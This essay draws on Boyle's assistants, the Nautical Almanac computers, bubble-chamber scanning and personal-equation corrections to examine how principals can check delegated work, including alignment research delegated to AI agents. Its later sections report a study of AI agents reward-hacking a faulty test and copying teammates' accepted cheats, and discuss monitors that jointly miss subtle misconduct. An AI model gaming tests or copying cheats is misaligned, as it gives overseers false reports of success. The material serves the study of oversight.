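# How scientists checked, credited and trusted work they delegated to technicians and instruments, and what this means for delegating alignment research to AI

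## Boyle's assistants and the problem of unseen work

Scientists have long published results that depend on work they delegated. Assistants took readings, paid calculators worked out tables, and instruments registered things that no one saw directly. The principal is the scientist who commissions the work, publishes it and answers for it. The delegate is the person, instrument or AI system that does the work. A principal usually sees only part of what a delegate does and has to decide how far to trust the rest. Historians of science have studied how principals made that decision from the seventeenth century onwards. Their cases are useful now because AI companies delegate much of their own research to AI systems, including research on whether AI systems are safe.

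Robert Boyle (1627–1691) is an early principal whose habits historians know well. He was a son of the Earl of Cork, an early Fellow of the Royal Society and the author of famous experiments on air pressure. From the late 1660s he lived in his sister's house in Pall Mall, London, and kept a laboratory there. In *The Invisible Technician*, the historian Steven Shapin (1989) asked who else worked in the laboratory.

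### The people at the pump

Boyle called his assistants "laborants", "operators" or servants. They kept the furnaces going, prepared chemicals, built and mended apparatus, took readings and wrote down what happened. Boyle had weak eyes and poor health, and he dictated much of his writing. A few assistants, above all Robert Hooke, became well known in their own right, but Boyle did not name most of them in his books.

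The air pump that Hooke largely built for Boyle in 1659 was laborious to operate. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) describes a glass vessel of about thirty quarts above a brass cylinder with a wooden piston. The operator opened a stopcock, put in a valve and wound the piston down, which drew air out of the glass. He then closed the stopcock, took out the valve and drove the piston up to expel the air. He repeated this until he could hardly move the piston, when those present accepted that there was a working vacuum. A leak at any joint could spoil the trial.

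The printed narratives show little of this work. Where Boyle wrote that "I" or "we" did something, somebody else may well have done it. Shapin found that Boyle's texts mention assistants mainly when something went wrong. A successful trial was supposed to show a fact about air, which did not depend on who had worked the piston. But a failed trial needed an explanation, and blaming a careless operator left Boyle's claim about air intact. The books therefore record many of the assistants' mistakes and very little of their routine skilled work, so nobody can work out an error rate from them.

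### Whose word counted

Boyle's readers relied on his accounts of work they had not seen, roughly as he relied on his operators' accounts of work he had not seen. Shapin wrote in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England* that "what we cannot see, we must take on trust", and that those who withhold trust can only go on suspecting.

Boyle's answer was to have more people witness his experiments. He borrowed the argument from criminal law, where one witness was not enough to convict a man of murder but two equally credible witnesses ordinarily were, because their separate probabilities added up to a "moral certainty". According to Shapin's *Pump and Circumstance*, Boyle performed early air-pump trials in front of other people, and he named the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren as witnesses to the experiment he prized most. Hooke proposed that people who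 attended the Royal Society's experiments should sign the register.

Boyle also wrote out his procedures so that readers could repeat them, but few did, because pumps were expensive and unreliable. Shapin could trace only a handful in the decade after 1659, in London, Oxford, The Hague and Paris, and probably or possibly in Cambridge and Halifax. Boyle admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two pumps that worked.

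Witnesses and replication were meant to persuade the public that Boyle's reports were true, but they did little to help Boyle check a trial that an assistant ran alone and reported to him afterwards. He had to judge one person's word, and the custom of the time was to judge it largely by rank. Shapin's *The House of Experiment* gives the example of Arthur Coga, whom the Royal Society chose in 1667 to receive a transfusion of sheep's blood. Coga was available because he was poor and possibly mad, but he was also a Cambridge graduate, so the Fellows could credit his account of how he felt.

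However, a witness's rank did not always determine whether Boyle believed him. In a 1672 reply to the philosopher Henry More, Boyle discounted the testimony of "ignorant divers" about water pressure. He preferred the effects of water on inanimate bodies, which could not give "partial informations", meaning biased ones. Yet Shapin notes that Boyle was willing to credit divers in an essay on the temperature of the sea's depths. Their rank was the same in both cases, but in the essay their testimony did not conflict with an argument Boyle was defending, and something similar happened with his own assistants.

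### Denis Papin

Denis Papin is the assistant whose work is easiest to trace. He was a French physician who had worked on air pumps with Christiaan Huygens in Paris before he came to London in the 1670s. Boyle took him on for a new series of experiments on air. The results appeared in Latin in 1680 and in English in 1682 as the second part of Boyle's *A continuation of new experiments physico-mechanical*, and Boyle was the only named author.

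According to Shapin, Papin built the instrument, ran the trials, recorded them, wrote much of the text and drew some of the inferences. That Papin drew inferences matters most for trust, because a principal who delegates only the pumping can still look at the readings and draw conclusions independently. Boyle also delegated part of the reasoning, so Papin could make an error in the apparatus, the readings, the wording or the conclusions, and it could reach Boyle as part of a single finished account.

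A year later, Papin published *A New Digester or Engine for Softning Bones* under his own name, and the book shows how he worked. It describes an early pressure cooker, a screwed-down brass cylinder in which water could get much hotter than in an open pot. He reports pressures such as "nine times stronger" than the air's and explains how he got them. A small pipe in the lid ended in a valve, which was held shut by a rod with a weight on it.

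- Papin took from Boyle's experiments the figure that ordinary air presses on a one-inch hole with about 12 pounds. The opening of his pipe was to such a hole as 4 to 25, so the air pressed on it with about 2 pounds.
- The rod was 12 inches long and met the valve 1 inch from its pivot. One pound at the far end therefore bore on the valve like 12 pounds, or six times the ordinary pressure.
- The rod alone, he found by trial, added another 4 pounds, or two pressures. If water escaped with one pound hanging at the end, the pressure inside was about eight times that of the air.

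Each step could go wrong without affecting the final number in any visible way. The valve sealed only if the paper under it stayed wet. The weight on the rod did not indicate the pressure in the separate inner pot that held the meat, as Papin learned when pots broke. He had no suitable thermometer, so he gauged the heat by letting a drop of water fall on the lid and counting the swings of a three-foot pendulum until it dried. The book recommends a purpose-built furnace, but Papin admits that he never built one and worked in a chimney corner.

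He reported the cooking trials just as candidly. On 2 June he lit seven ounces of coal under a breast of mutton, and it came out tasting burnt. Two days later he used slightly less coal but blew the fire harder, and burnt the meat worse. On 6 June five ounces cooked the meat properly, and he kept to that rule afterwards. Someone given only the rule would not know about the two failures, or that how he blew the fire could matter more than the weight of coal.

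Papin wrote all this down because his readers were housekeepers and tradesmen who would have to work the engine themselves. When he worked for Boyle, Boyle learned this kind of thing only if Papin thought to mention it or Boyle thought to ask.

### How Boyle checked

According to Shapin, Boyle took several precautions rather than accept Papin's results on faith. He chose an assistant he judged competent, attended the chief experiments, asked for reports on the others, had the written narratives read to him, and had doubtful trials repeated.

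Choosing Papin was probably the most valuable of these. Few people in England could have matched the years of experience he already had with a rare and difficult machine. But a principal can use a good record only to judge the worker in general, not to learn whether the valve leaked on a particular day.

Boyle came closest to knowing the work directly when he attended the trials himself and could see how Papin handled the pump and whether the effect appeared. But he could not attend every trial, and those he watched were not a fair sample of the rest. He had picked them for their importance, and Papin, who almost certainly knew Boyle was there, may have sealed the joints more carefully than when Boyle was away.

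The reports and the readings aloud covered much more of the work with less effort. Boyle knew the subject thoroughly, so he could question an account that contradicted itself or left out a step he knew to be necessary, but a coherent account that was mistaken would give him no reason to ask. Everything he heard this way came from Papin, and Boyle's own argument from the criminal courts implies that several accounts from one witness still count as one witness.

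Repeating a trial could expose errors that the other precautions missed, but it meant doing the work again. A second trial with the same pump and operator can also reproduce the same fault. Boyle repeated trials selectively. He doubted his assistants mostly when a result was ambiguous or unwelcome, so he did the least checking on results he expected.

This habit made some sense, because Boyle had good grounds for many of his expectations, and a reading that contradicts well-supported knowledge is more likely than others to be a mistake. With limited time, he would find more errors per hour by checking the surprises. But the errors he missed would tend to favour his expectations. In an invented example, an assistant makes ten mistakes in a hundred trials, five that favour the principal's hypothesis and five that count against it. The principal repeats only the results that count against it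 and corrects every mistake among them. The record now has half as many mistakes, but the five that remain all favour the hypothesis, so they bias the record instead of cancelling each other out. The principal will also come away with the impression that the assistant errs only when the results are disappointing.

### Why the book was Boyle's

Modern journals tie authorship to contribution, and by that standard Papin had a strong claim to a place on the title page. Shapin explains that Boyle was the sole author because he had authority over the work. Boyle controlled the house where it was done and directed it, and the people who did it were his servants or in his pay. Their labour counted as his, much as a household's acts counted as its master's. Readers who had never heard of Papin could still believe the book, because a gentleman of known character had put his name to it and would be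 discredited if it proved false.

Papin seems to have accepted this. In *A New Digester* he calls the 1680 volume a book of "the Honourable Mr. Boyle" and mentions that some experiments with his screwed vessel had already appeared in it. He also says he thought of the engine while experimenting on compression for Boyle. By then, though, he was a Fellow of the Royal Society. Its Council ordered the *Digester* printed on 8 December 1680, and the order was signed by Christopher Wren, whom Boyle had named as a witness twenty years earlier. The two books appeared so close together that Papin's change of position, rather than a sudden growth in his skill, explains why he was an assistant in one and an author in the other.

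Boyle's authority over his servants also gave him some control over their conduct. Shapin discusses a draft oath in which a technician entering Boyle's service would promise to be faithful and to keep secret whatever processes Boyle told him to. Such an oath guards against an assistant selling a recipe, but not against a loyal assistant misreading a gauge. Putting the master's name on the title page had a similar limit. Readers knew whom to blame for an error, which gave Boyle a motive to look for errors but did not help him find them.

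### Research that AI systems carry out

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. For instance, a researcher might train a model not to deceive its users and then test whether the training worked. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research steps with little human direction. When a company assigns alignment research to such agents, as Anthropic has done in experiments with automated researchers, the company is the principal and the agents are its delegates.

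Most available figures on how much AI companies delegate cover all AI research and development, of which alignment is one part. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when computing served safety and capability equally, it counted that computing as capability. If that week was typical, the research that AI carries out leans more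 towards safety than the company's research overall.

Anthropic obtained the 26% from ratings by its own models, so its measurement of how much work it delegates is itself partly delegated. The word "leads" also does not imply independence. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described Claude as strong at carrying out well-specified experiments, but with large gaps remaining when it had to use judgement in choosing goals. This is similar to the division of labour in Pall Mall, where Boyle commissioned the inquiry and Papin ran the trials, though Papin also drew conclusions.

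METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported that METR analysed about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. The estimate is rough. Globaia reports in a summary that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers.

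METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Readers therefore know who the witness was and what it concluded, but much of the account is missing. Boyle published both his witnesses' names and a long account of what they saw. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would add more witnesses, but how much the public benefits will depend on how much they are allowed to disclose.

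Anthropic's own researchers already have inside access, and they still cannot watch the work. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Boyle could at least attend the main experiments of a single assistant, Papin. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion of these screening decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. This screening can stop a forbidden action, but an agent can still reach a wrong conclusion using only permitted actions, which is the more common failure in research.

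Developers who delegate alignment research to AI could doubt results selectively in much the same way Boyle did. A developer who hopes that a training method has stopped a model from deceiving people will scrutinize a report that the method failed, but may accept a report that it worked with little checking. If the report of success is wrong, the developer may release a model that still deceives people.

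Boyle and an AI company can both ask what a principal can learn about work without redoing it. Redoing everything would settle a good deal, but it would also use up the time that delegation was meant to save, and that time is growing. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR could tell which attempts had succeeded because its tasks had checkable answers. A principal who has asked a research agent whether a model is safe has no such answer to check against, and repeating 27 hours of work by hand would take a skilled person most of a week.

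## Having two workers do the same task

A principal who has no time to repeat a delegate's work can give the same task to a second delegate and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the principal has some reason to believe them, but less if both delegates could have made the same mistake. Nevil Maskelyne used this method to produce the British *Nautical Almanac* from 1765.

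### The Nautical Almanac

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, head of the Greenwich observatory, in 1765, and he wanted sailors to find their longitude by the Moon. A sailor measured the angle between the Moon and a star, worked out the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur, and compared it with local time to get his longitude. The calculation took over four hours. Maskelyne's almanac cut this to half an hour by listing the angles in advance for every three hours of every day of the year, as the historian Mary Croarken explained in a talk printed in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007).

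Somebody had to calculate them. A single entry could need 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations, mostly on eight-figure numbers in base 60. At worst, one wrong digit could put a ship 60 miles from where its navigator believed it was. Maskelyne hired human computers, people who calculated for pay, to do the work at home. Colonial Williamsburg, in an article on the computer Mary Edwards, gives the rate in 1773 as six pounds and five shillings for each month of tables. He proceeded as follows:

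1. Maskelyne sent each new computer a set of books and tables, with written "computing rules" for every type of calculation. He insisted that computers follow the rules, and when he changed one he wrote to each of them, often with a worked example.
2. He gave each month of the almanac to two computers. They posted their handwritten tables back to Greenwich, some after three or four weeks and others after three or four months.
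3. He sent both sets to a third person, the comparer, who checked them against each other and wrote back to the computers with corrections. The comparer also calculated some typical values independently, in case both computers had made the same systematic error.
4. For the Moon's position the two computers did different work. One calculated it for each noon and the other, the "anti-computer", for each midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and took differences between neighbouring entries, which expose a stray number in a smooth series. Only then did the computers go on to the three-hourly positions and the angles.
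5. Once a year Maskelyne compared the almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published a list of errors where necessary.

According to Royal Museums Greenwich, he settled the almanac's layout within months of arriving in March 1765, and the tables for 1767 were ready for the printer by the end of 1766.

Maskelyne could rely on the tables themselves, whereas Boyle had relied heavily on knowing his assistant. For years Maskelyne had officially employed a clergyman, John Edwards. When Edwards died in 1784, it turned out that his wife Mary had been doing the calculations all along. Her tables had gone through the same comparison as everyone else's, so Maskelyne kept giving her work.

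The two computers followed the same rules and looked up values in the same books, so comparing their results could miss errors in those rules and books. The astronomer Francis Baily later found more than 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables from which computers had long worked out the almanac. Two careful people who looked up the same wrong value would have agreed with each other, and the comparer would have agreed with them if the spot calculations used the same book.

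The French almanac was the only check from outside the group, and it may not have been fully independent. In 1774 a critic calling himself "A Sea Officer" noticed that parts of the two almanacs were the same and accused the British of copying. A historian writing for Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) thinks the French had copied from the British. Whoever copied, Maskelyne could not use agreement on those entries as evidence that they were right.

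The almanac had an excellent reputation for accuracy in Maskelyne's lifetime. Croarken credits much of this to the training he gave his computers and to the checks they made on their own tables before posting them. She notes that repeating a calculation is not the most effective way to find errors. Maskelyne's successors inherited the arrangement, but Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) write in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* that the work seems to have suffered after he died in 1811, and that the almanac's accuracy later attracted satire and criticism.

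### Two computers in one coffee house

In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchins, a vicar, received two sets of tables that were too similar to have been computed independently. Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins had been copying from each other. Both lived in London, moved in the same social circle and went to the same coffee house. According to Croarken, Maskelyne promptly fired them and demanded money for the extra work they had caused Hitchins. He then tried to assign each month's tables to two people who lived far apart.

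The dismissal may not have been final. Maskelyne's ledger, which Cambridge University Library catalogues as *Account book for computers and comparers, 1766*, has accounts for both men running from 1768 to 1778. He may have rehired them or just left the accounts open.

Hitchins caught the copying because he knew roughly how much two honest computers disagreed. People who work through thousands of long calculations make mistakes, and they make them in different places. Two sets of tables with hardly any discrepancies therefore looked more suspicious to him than two sets with the usual number. A comparer who had never handled honest pairs, or who took few discrepancies as a good sign, would have accepted the copied tables as unusually accurate.

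### Honest workers who make the same mistake

Sending human computers to opposite ends of England made it harder for them to copy each other's work, but it didn't prevent two honest people from making the same mistake. In July 1834 Dionysius Lardner, a popular writer and lecturer on science, described several such cases in the *Edinburgh Review*.

Many published logarithm tables were copied from earlier ones. People preparing logarithm tables for the survey of Ireland found the same six errors in several apparently independent tables. A wider search found them in thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a set printed in Chinese characters. The errors came from tables that Adriaan Vlacq had published at Gouda in 1628. One of them probably arose during printing, when two loose pieces of type came out and the pressmen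 put them back in each other's places. Checking one of these tables against another would not have revealed the six errors, because both tables contained them.

Lardner's other cases involved no copying. Gaspard de Prony directed the calculation of enormous tables for the French government in the 1790s, and sometimes three or more of his human computers, working separately, returned the same wrong number. Baily found a similar error in a star catalogue of the Astronomical Society. Two people had separately calculated the position of the star χ Cephei and got the same wrong figure. William Stratford examined the catalogue with great care but missed the error. Baily suspected a mistake, recalculated the position himself and got the same wrong figure. He found his slip only when he went over his work again. Some step in that calculation was evidently easy to get wrong.

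Lardner was not a neutral reporter. His article extravagantly championed the machine Charles Babbage was trying to build to calculate and print tables, and according to *Automatic Computation*, Babbage supplied most of its technical material. Lardner also used errors in tables for dramatic effect in his lectures, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner*. His only support for the Prony story is his word that he has "reason to know" it. The χ Cephei case is better evidence, because he cites the Astronomical Society's *Memoirs* for it. Neither case shows how often such coincidences happened, but a little arithmetic shows that even uncommon ones can do damage.

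Suppose two human computers each get 1 entry in 100 wrong, and a wrong entry is equally likely to take any of ten wrong values. If their errors are independent, both get the same entry wrong once in 10,000 entries (1/100 × 1/100). They give the same wrong value in a tenth of those cases, so the comparer misses a wrong entry about once in 100,000 entries. Now suppose a tenth of each computer's errors come from a shared source, such as a misprint in a book they both use. These errors affect 1 entry in 1,000, and the comparer misses all of them because the two computers give the same wrong value.

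| In 100,000 entries | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Entries each computer gets wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements the comparer sees | about 1,990 | about 1,790 |
| Wrong entries on which the two agree | about 1 | about 100 |

Undetected errors rise a hundredfold, while disagreements fall by a tenth. A comparer would hardly notice the drop in disagreements, and might attribute it to more careful computers. Hiring a third computer would not help much, because all three would copy the same misprint. They would still agree on a wrong value about once in 1,000 entries, compared with about once in 100 million if their errors were independent.

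### Counting what two scanners missed

In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists also had two people do the same task so that they could estimate how much both had missed. They worked with film from bubble chambers, which are vessels of liquid, often hydrogen, in which a charged particle leaves a trail of tiny bubbles that a camera can photograph. Rosenfeld's *Digital Computer Analysis of Data from Hydrogen Bubble Chambers at Berkeley* describes how physicists or technicians looked through the film for, say, all interactions involving strange particles, a class of short-lived particles, and noted each event and its frame number in a scan book. A typical experiment ran for about a month and yielded some 10,000 events to measure.

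A scanner who misses events leaves no wrong entry for anyone to find. The physicist still needs to know how many there were, because the rate at which a reaction occurs depends on the count. So a second scanner went through the same film without seeing the first one's notes. If the first found n1 events, the second found n2, and n12 appear in both scan books, the physicist estimated the true number as

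N = n1 × n2 / n12

The physicist uses the events that the first scanner found to test the second. If the second scanner also found 90% of them, the physicist assumes that the second scanner finds 90% of all events, and divides n2 by 0.9 to estimate the total. Ecologists count fish in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

This works if the second scanner's chance of finding an event does not depend on whether the first scanner found it. But some events are harder to find than others, and both scanners are likely to miss a track that is short, faint or at an awkward angle. Suppose the film holds 1,000 events, 900 easy and 100 hard, and each scanner finds 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

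| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events on the film | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found by each scanner | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Found by both | about 812 | 4 | about 816 |
| Found by neither | about 2 | 64 | about 66 |

The formula gives 875 × 875 / 816, or about 938 events. Together the two scanners found about 934 different events, so the physicist concludes that they missed about 4. They actually missed about 66, nearly all of them hard. Each scanner also appears to find 93% of the events but really finds 87.5%.

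If the physicist can tell easy events from hard ones, applying the formula to each group separately fixes the problem. For the hard events it gives 20 × 20 / 4 = 100, which is correct. But this estimate depends on only four shared events. If there had by chance been three or five, it would have been 133 or 80. The physicist also has to know what makes an event hard, which is difficult to learn because the events nobody has seen can't be examined. Statisticians have proposed alternatives to the simple formula. A 1971 paper offered several, and a follow-up, *A Comparison Of Some Models in Visual Scanning Experiments* (online 2012), assesses how adequate each is in specific situations.

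### How often AI models make the same error

AI developers can run the same comparison with language models, which underlie most research agents. Different companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so there is reason to expect shared errors, and researchers have measured them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The measure excludes questions that both get right, so two models do not look alike merely because both are good. Pairs of models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, shared many more of their errors than other pairs, and so did pairs of more accurate models. The more accurate models may share errors because they fail mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Whatever the cause,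 a principal who relies on agreement will accept the shared wrong answer, and the pattern suggests that this problem may grow as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a question offers three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right only 80% of the time, but whose errors were independent, would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

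At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though, so on most questions where the majority was wrong, some model had the right answer. A majority vote discards those correct answers. Maskelyne's comparer had only two sets of tables, so he could not settle a discrepancy by vote and had to find out which computer was wrong. An AI developer with fifteen answers can also investigate discrepancies, even when only one answer differs from the rest, but someone then has to check those questions.

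Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

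A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent workers. If n equally accurate workers have errors with correlation r, averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent workers, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI judges titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula, nine votes are equivalent to two independent ones when the correlation is about 0.44.

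The double-scanning problem also applies to monitors, which are AI systems that read another system's code, actions or reasoning and flag misconduct. A developer could run two monitors over the same logs and use their overlap to estimate how much misconduct both missed. If crude misconduct is easy for both to catch and subtle misconduct is hard for both, the estimate will be too low for the same reason as with the film, and most of the misconduct they missed will be subtle.

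### Agents that can see each other's work

Keech and Robbins had to meet to copy, but AI research agents often work from shared files, where each can read what the others have submitted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects their honesty. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 experiments, with hypotheses and analyses fixed beforehand, on 20,111 agents. Each agent was one session in which one of six leading models submitted work.

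Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to use special tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

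Vaid used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in fourteen of the experiments. Among agents running on that model, 7% cheated when working alone, 4% cheated after seeing only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In another experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

A comparer would have trouble catching these cheats. Hitchins looked for tables that were too similar, but in the first experiment, where Vaid checked for copying, every agent that cheated had written original code. Their programs all returned the same wrong answer on the input that mattered, so comparing outputs would have shown agreement. The faulty test acted like the misprint in a shared book, except that agents could see it was wrong and usually resisted using it until a teammate had got away with it.

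Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents treat the accepted label as permission, and in their written reasoning they often cited it as grounds for copying. The other is that agents learn how to cheat from the record, which contains working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread, which seems the obvious thing to try.

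In a larger experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but was only 12% after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The agents in the 44% and 2% groups happened to have different neighbours, so comparing them gives weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid changed only the record. The cheating stopped on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

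Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In small teams where an honest teammate gave a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted in the record.

The experiments used one kind of task, programming with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they do not show how often a first cheat appears among agents doing real research. But a first cheat can appear without being planted. When Vaid told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained any cheats to copy.

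### Cheap repetition and different developers

Maskelyne paid two people to compute each month of tables and waited weeks or months for the results. An AI developer can repeat a run, often at modest cost, and can run fifty copies at once. The developer can also keep the copies apart far more reliably than Maskelyne could keep his workers apart, by giving each copy its own files and no way to send messages.

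Vaid's figures allow a rough estimate of how much it helps to keep two agents separate. If two isolated agents each cheat independently on 7% of tasks, both cheat on about 1 task in 200. If the second agent can see that the first one cheated and had its work accepted, and then cheats 94% of the time itself, both cheat on about 1 task in 15. The first figure is optimistic, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably makes the other more likely to cheat too. Even so, a developer that wants a second opinion should not let the second agent read the first one's answer.

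Running the same model several times on a task is a good way to catch accidental errors. If one agent misreads a file or draws an unlucky random sample, another run will probably give a different result. But repeated runs are poor at catching errors the model makes every time, because each copy has had the same training. Fifty runs may therefore agree on an answer that is still wrong.

Models from different developers offer a better second opinion. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A principal who had given the same problems to Claude and to gpt-5.6-luna would have learned about the bad test at once, provided that someone read the dissenting report. This advantage may not be stable, since Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying reward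 hacks from teammates' code far more often than a GPT model did. Models from different developers may also still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the highest correlation, 0.82, was between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two agents given the same alignment research task can reach opposite conclusions without either making an error, whereas any difference Maskelyne's comparer found between two numbers meant that someone had made a mistake. Suppose a developer asks two agents whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. One may test the model with role-play and the other with factual questions. To get comparable results, the developer can write rules, like the almanac's computing rules, that require both agents to use the same test of deception on the same data. But both agents then rely on that test, as the almanac's computers relied on a shared book, and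 if the model has merely learned to behave well on it, both will report that the training worked.

A developer could use both approaches. Some pairs of agents would follow the same procedure, to catch slips, and others would design their own tests, to catch faults in the procedure. The second kind of comparison takes more work, because a person has to find out why the results differ. How many pairs of each kind to run would depend on how often the agents make the same mistakes in alignment research. Researchers have so far measured shared mistakes on questions whose answers they already knew, such as points of Colombian law. Shared mistakes are hard to measure where nobody can yet say which answers are wrong.

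## Measuring and correcting an observer's errors

A principal who knows the usual error in a delegate's readings can correct them without repeating the work. Nineteenth-century astronomers learned to correct observers' star timings this way. They started from a case in the 1790s, when Maskelyne dismissed an assistant at his telescope for a persistent error in timing stars.

### Kinnebrook's late stars

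Greenwich set its clock by the stars. The telescope pointed only along the north-south line, and five vertical wires crossed its field of view. An observer timed a star as it passed each wire and averaged the five times. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the "eye-and-ear" method of timing. The observer looked at the clock, counted its one-second beats by ear, and noted how far the star was from the wire at the beats just before and after it crossed. If the star was 6 units short of the wire at beat 12 and 4 units past it at beat 13, it had crossed at 12.6 seconds.

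Maskelyne believed this method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. In January 1796 he dismissed David Kinnebrook, who was recording transits up to 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. The sky turns 360 degrees in a day, or 15 arcseconds every second (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), so an error of 0.8 seconds shifted the measured position of a star on the celestial equator by 12 arcseconds. The same angle spans about 370 metres along the Earth's equator.

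Maskelyne called Kinnebrook diligent and useful in other respects, and supposed that he had slipped into "some irregular and confused method of his own". The two also had friction over other matters. Kinnebrook had broken a wire in the telescope, annoyed Maskelyne by writing to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet, and declined to court a woman Maskelyne recommended to him. Maskelyne dismissed him within a fortnight of his letter home about her. Mollon and Perkins think the timing error was a sound pretext but perhaps not the real reason. Maskelyne later hired him to calculate for the *Nautical Almanac* at home, which didn't involve timing stars.

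The observing books also show that Kinnebrook's times became less consistent, as well as being late. Mollon and Perkins measured how much the intervals between successive wires varied for each star. The typical standard deviation was 0.27 seconds for Maskelyne in May 1794, 0.35 for Kinnebrook that October and 0.46 for Kinnebrook a year later. By then Kinnebrook was rounding most readings instead of estimating tenths. Maskelyne could have subtracted a constant 0.8 seconds from Kinnebrook's times, but the growing scatter would have remained.

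### Bessel's comparisons

Friedrich Bessel, the astronomer at Königsberg in Prussia, read about Kinnebrook's dismissal in a German history of Greenwich printed in 1816. Hoffmann (2007), in *Constant differences*, quotes an 1819 letter in which Bessel still thought an observer could train himself out of such an error. By 1823 he had changed his mind. He reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to observe earlier, to get closer to what everyone took to be right, but had not managed it. Bessel called the effect an involuntary constant difference. Later astronomers called it the personal equation, using "equation" to mean a correction.

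To measure an observer's error, two observers time the same stars and take the average difference between their times. If B is on average 0.8 seconds later than A, the astronomer subtracts 0.8 seconds from each of B's times.

| Star | A's time (s) | B's time (s) | B minus A | B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
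| 4 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 0.9 | 48.1 |

A's and B's times now agree to within a tenth of a second, but only because the correction shifted B's times to match A's. If A's times are half a second early, B's corrected times are too.

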